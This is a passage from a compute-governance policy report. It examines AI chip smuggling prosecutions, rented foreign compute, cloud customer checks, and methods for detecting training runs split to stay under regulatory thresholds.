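Supply also constrains evaders. Unlike a hacking program, which anyone can copy at almost no cost, each chip has to be manufactured, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. According to Ansari, China is investing heavily to reduce its dependence on those companies, and assessments of its progress differ widely. If it succeeded, sanctioned countries might find a new supplier, and their position on a scale of evaders could change within a few years.

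AI also makes it easier to turn compute into hacking skill. A state with many chips can use many copies of a capable model as hackers, without spending years training people. A state with skilled hackers has no equally direct way to get chips. AI may therefore help the imaginary wealthy state more than it helps North Korea, which already has skilled hackers. In time, hacking skill and compute could go together more often, because chips would provide both.

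The different speeds are a serious difficulty for designers of hardware-enabled mechanisms. If development and deployment take between five and a half and eight years, a design started now will have to resist attackers who have several more generations of AI to help them. Designers can use the same models to look for flaws before manufacture, but flaws in finished hardware are much harder to fix than flaws in software. At the current rate, a dollar would buy about six to twelve times as much computing power by the end of that period. An overseer could plan for that by recalculating prices every year, but might have to reassess evaders' hacking skill whenever a much stronger model appeared.

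## What chip smuggling and rented foreign compute show

The case for ranking evaders by money, chips and concealment rests mostly on cost models, because no treaty limiting compute is in force and so there are no violations to study. The closest observed behaviour is the smuggling of AI chips from the United States to China. American prosecutors have described who took part in several schemes, what they bought and how they hid it.

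### Four prosecutions

A Houston case produced the first American conviction for smuggling AI chips. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The company had been dormant since 2014. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) reports that it became active in October 2024 and agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160.8 million. More than $50 million of its funding came from China, and Hsu and others falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. About $50 million worth of chips reached China before the scheme ended in May 2025, and the authorities stopped roughly $100 million more.

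Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, but had not convicted either when they announced Hsu's plea. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that investigators seized a shipment in Atlanta in February 2025 because its paperwork was wrong, and that an undercover agent saw workers at a New Jersey warehouse putting an invented brand's labels on Nvidia chips.

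A case involving the server maker Super Micro is much larger, but most of it is still unproven. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2026, names Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that the three directed a company in Southeast Asia to pose as the final user and buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

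The scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is at large. On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao, and alleged that some of the diversion was for a company called Megaspeed and its customers (US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026)). Prosecutors have surveillance footage of Sun preparing for a government inspection, but they have not said in their announcements what first alerted them.

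The third case has only one defendant, Greg Lui. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China, using false paperwork and routing them through third countries. An FBI official said that Lui sold them to the Chinese government. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer* (2026) dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024, but he was not arrested until October 2026. Prosecutors have not proved these allegations, and their announcement credits the FBI's investigation without describing how it started.

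In the fourth case, the buyers allegedly failed. The Daily Signal reports a March 2026 complaint against three people, Zheng, Kelly and English, who allegedly tried between May 2023 and about February 2024 to order 750 servers through companies in Thailand for about $170 million. Of these servers, 600 had restricted chips. Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off the authorities, and Nvidia told CRN (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*) that the group never received any chips from it. Super Micro's co-founder was allegedly running a separate scheme at the time.

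### The cases on RAND's scale

The table places each case on RAND's scale separately by the value of the goods, the number of people charged and the hacking skill reported. The chip counts for the Super Micro and Lui cases are estimates that assume H100s at $41,000 each, including the server, based on Rahman's prices. The true counts may be lower if the goods included newer chips, which cost more but are faster.

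| Case | Status | Value of goods | Chips | People charged | Hacking reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | Guilty pleas by Hsu and his company; two others charged | $160.8 million (OC5) | 7,032 | 3 (OC3) | None (OC1) |
| Super Micro | One guilty plea; allegations against three others | $2.5 billion bought (above OC5), at least $510 million diverted (OC5) | About 12,000 for the $510 million | 4 (OC3) | None (OC1) |
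| Lui | Allegation | Over $300 million (OC5) | About 7,000 | 1 (OC1 or OC2) | None (OC1) |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Allegation; purchase failed | $170 million sought (OC5) | Up to 4,800, if each server held eight | 3 (OC3) | None (OC1) |

The cases suggest that people can move very large amounts of compute without hacking. The defendants mainly used front companies, false documents and fake labels. Liaw's position inside Super Micro, which RAND would count as insider access, may have been the most useful asset in that case. Sun also allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm while answering an inspector's questions, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). RAND includes tricking people among its methods of attack, so the smugglers had some of the skills on its scale.

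The evidence that only a few people were needed is weaker. Prosecutors charge those they can identify and build a case against, which leaves out many who helped. Gong's relabelling operation had paid workers, and the Super Micro scheme involved executives at the buying company, several brokers, a logistics firm and customers in China. Some of them may not have known they were doing anything illegal. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in a separate Taiwanese case named nine people, close to the size of RAND's ten-person OC3 team. The case concerned 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly entered China. If each server held eight chips about as fast as Nvidia's B200, those 74 amount to roughly 1,300 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in about six months.

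The value column also overstates how rich the smugglers were. RAND's budget is what an attacker spends on an operation, while a smuggler mostly passes on the customer's money. Hsu needed suppliers who would accept his orders and customers who would pay in advance, not $160 million of his own. The concealment (labels, empty offices and casual labour) probably cost little. An overseer who placed him in OC5 because of the sums involved would expect something like 1,000 experts with a state behind them.

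Some prosecutions involve less than $100 million. In Tampa, the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* accuses four people of a scheme that OODA Loop's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* values at $3.89 million. The department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes two people in California who allegedly exported chips worth tens of millions. In these cases, the number of people charged is a poor guide to the amount of compute moved. Lui, who allegedly acted through his own company, accounts for about 75 times the value of the four-person Tampa scheme.

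### What smuggling cases can and cannot reveal about evasion

Court cases include only schemes that were discovered, so they may overrepresent careless smugglers and miss groups skilled enough to alter a supplier's sales records. But if the simplest methods often work, even a skilled group has little reason to use more sophisticated ones. The Defense Science Board found the same with cyber attackers.

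The overseer in these cases was also weak. CyberScoop cites Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, who considers smuggling of advanced chips widespread and notes that a single shipment has cost more than the yearly enforcement budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers the controls. The smugglers were skilled enough to evade this agency, but they might need more skill to evade a better-funded one.

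Smuggling a chip is also different from hiding a training run. A smuggler has to deceive suppliers and customs officers only until delivery, and the buyer in China can then install the chips in an ordinary data centre. Under a treaty that bound China too, someone would also have to hide the training run until it finished. The prosecutions provide almost no evidence about whether people like Hsu could do that.

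The Super Micro case comes closest to it because the alleged deception had to continue after the chips were gone. The company's auditors and the Commerce Department expected to find the servers in Southeast Asia, so the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. EconoTimes reports that the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, about three months after many of the real ones had left. On 18 December, the night before a Commerce Department inspection, a camera allegedly filmed Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

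An inspector under a chip registry would face the same problem. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require nearly all clusters to be registered, but a register does not help if inspectors only count boxes and read labels. They would have to check that each machine works and is the one on the register. The replicas are evidence that a group with no reported hacking ability can defeat a weak hardware inspection, but not that it could defeat location checks built into the chips, which would probably take more technical skill.

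Export controls can also change faster than a scale that ranks evaders. On the day prosecutors announced Hsu's plea, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to China. Of the 7,032 chips Hsu had ordered, 3,160 were H200s. CyberScoop quotes Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council official, who argues that prosecutors should still enforce the law as it stood, and that a black market leaves chips in unknown hands. For an overseer, though, a buyer who smuggles chips one year and imports them legally the next has not become better or worse at concealment.

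### How much compute smugglers have moved

The goods that allegedly reached China add up to a rough minimum of around 22,000 H100s. That includes about 12,400 for the $510 million in the Super Micro case, 7,300 for Lui, and about 2,200 for Hsu, based on his $50 million and the average price he agreed to pay. The total assumes that the allegations are true, and it leaves out the rest of the $2.5 billion because prosecutors have not said how much of it went to China in total.

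Estimates that include undiscovered smuggling are much less certain. The CNAS report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. For an upper limit, an overseer could use Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of roughly a million chips worldwide that investigators could not trace to an owner, though many of those probably have nothing to do with smuggling.

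These figures are all large compared with what a single training run needs. The 2,200 chips that Hsu's scheme delivered could reach 10^25 FLOP in about three and a half months if they ran in one cluster at half their rated speed. Under the same conditions, the 22,000 chips from the three cases could reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time. Rahman estimates that spreading a 10^26 FLOP run across small unregistered sites would take about 75,000 chips, which is more than three times the 22,000-chip minimum but only about half of the central estimate for 2024.

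The totals are more useful for estimating how easily an evader could get chips than for describing any one evader, because the chips went to different buyers in different years. Hsu's scheme alone delivered four times the 544 chips in Rahman's plan for a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. A limit on chip supply therefore looks much less secure at the EU threshold than at California's, at least for an actor with access to the same smugglers.

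### Renting chips in other countries

A developer that cannot import chips may be able to rent them abroad. Chinese AI companies have connected over the internet to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, trained models on them, and brought the models home. This was often a lawful way to avoid US export controls without smuggling, because the controls restricted where the hardware went rather than who used it.

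Renting is also cheaper than building a hidden network. At $2 per H100-hour and half the rated speed, it costs about $11 million to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about $112 million to reach California's threshold of 10^26. Rahman's hidden networks for the same thresholds cost $30.7 million and $3.8 billion. An OC4 budget would almost cover renting enough compute to reach the EU threshold, and an OC5 budget would cover California's eight times over. The customer doesn't need a building, a large power supply or technicians, but the provider receives the payments and knows that somebody is using thousands of chips.

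The United States has now restricted this route. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* explains. EconoTimes reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department also announced a licence requirement for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

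That exception may be difficult to police. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. If such a Chinese-owned company counts as headquartered in the United States, its purchases could escape the licence requirement that would apply to a local buyer.

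The case of Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI developer, gives some idea of how much rented compute matters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. If the pace of releases were proportional to compute, about half of Moonshot's compute would be abroad, but this is only a guess because the pace also depends on staff, data and algorithms. The doubling is also a forecast, and the rule had been in force for less than three weeks by early December.

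The rule would slow Moonshot down but wouldn't stop it from releasing models. A scale of evaders should therefore count the chips an actor can rent along with those it owns. A company that owns few chips but has contracts in Malaysia could start a large run immediately, but could lose that ability overnight when the rules change.

The new rule also gives Chinese customers a reason to hide who they are. Before November, a Chinese company could rent chips in its own name. If a data centre's licence now depends on who its customers are, a Chinese customer might present itself as a firm from another country. The provider is in the best position to detect this by finding out who is behind an account.

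### Customer checks by cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud providers much as they use banks. Banks have to identify their customers, keep records and block suspicious payments. Cloud providers could likewise secure their customers' models, record how much compute each customer uses, verify who customers are and what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules.

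Providers already collect billing details and basic technical data about how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model and to estimate the compute used. Providers cannot tell from it what data the model is learning from or whether the developer has run a particular safety test. Checking those would require access to the customer's code and data, or further research on methods that let customers prove such facts without sharing either.

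Executive Order 14110 would have introduced part of this scheme in the United States. It told the government to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers, but the order's revocation removed the basis for their plan. They also warned that developers would move to less strict jurisdictions unless many countries adopted similar rules.

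Customer checks are also limited because some leading AI developers, including Google and Meta, run their own data centres and would be checking themselves. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, but an overseer would then be relying on the developer's own reports again.

The smuggling cases illustrate the other problem, that a false customer can look genuine. Hao Global had been a registered company for a decade and gave vacant office suites as business addresses. In the Tampa case, the buyer was a property firm that prosecutors say had never completed a property deal. A provider that only collected a name, an address and a payment method would probably have accepted both. To detect them, it would have had to ask why a dormant company or a property firm needed so much computing power.

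### Detecting a run split between providers

Even honest customer records may not expose compute structuring, the splitting of a run to stay under a threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, work out how providers could detect it. Their analysis depends on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten providers can support the training of a frontier model.
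2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and approximate compute without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers know who their customers are.
4. Providers share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
5. Customers want to finish a frontier model within about 18 months.

In the first of the method's two stages, a provider compares each job with thresholds for total compute, compute per second and the speed of the links between machines. The provider classifies a job as training if it exceeds all three thresholds, and as possible training if it exceeds only one or two. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the total-compute threshold at 10^24, so that the provider also notices jobs that are only parts of a larger run.

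The second stage adds up each customer's jobs, combining those that run in sequence and those that run simultaneously and exchange a lot of data. Suppose a customer runs 12 jobs in sequence, each of 9 × 10^24 operations. Each job is well below 10^26, but together they reach 1.08 × 10^26, so the customer would be due for inspection.

A customer could also try to disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation. Seferis and Fist argue that this would not help much, because false activity can only add to the compute and network traffic that a job needs, so the job would still exceed the thresholds. The disguise might make the job look less like training, but they would rather inspect some legitimate jobs than miss a disguised training run.

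That preference creates more work for providers at lower thresholds. The method also flags customers whose computing is fast enough to complete a prohibited run within three or four years. Completing 10^26 operations in three years would take about 2,100 H100s running at half their rated speed, which would cost around $37 million a year to rent. Few customers spend that much. At the EU threshold of 10^25, about 210 H100s would be enough, at a cost of less than $4 million a year, so providers would have to inspect many more ordinary businesses.

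Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they reason from the assumptions and do not test the method on real customers. They note that public records of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier accurately identified training from simple hardware readings, which gives some experimental support for the first stage, but it did not have to link jobs in different accounts.

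Linking the jobs in a divided run depends most on the assumption about identity. The method adds up jobs under one customer's name, so a run divided between several front companies would look like the work of several smaller customers. Data passing between the companies' jobs could still connect them if their compute providers shared records. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers only partly share such records and that the main difficulty would be getting the United States, the EU and China to cooperate. The assumption of fewer than ten providers may also be too optimistic for thresholds well below the frontier, because much smaller data centres could support runs of that size.

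They identify one technical case in which the method would fail, when simultaneous jobs exchange almost no data. The distributed experiments they cited involved models of up to about a billion parameters on four servers, with roughly 500 times less communication than usual. They thought the remaining traffic would be easy to recognise in a frontier run, because it would be large and occur at regular intervals. Covenant-72B, a much larger model, has since been trained over ordinary internet links.

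A site that used the whole of Rahman's 100-megabit link would still send about one terabyte a day. Many cloud customers send that much for other reasons, but Seferis and Fist expect a training job to exchange almost no data with the outside world, so a provider that can recognise training would have reason to suspect a job that sent this much. If future methods reduced the traffic to nearly zero, they think overseers might need checks built into the hardware.
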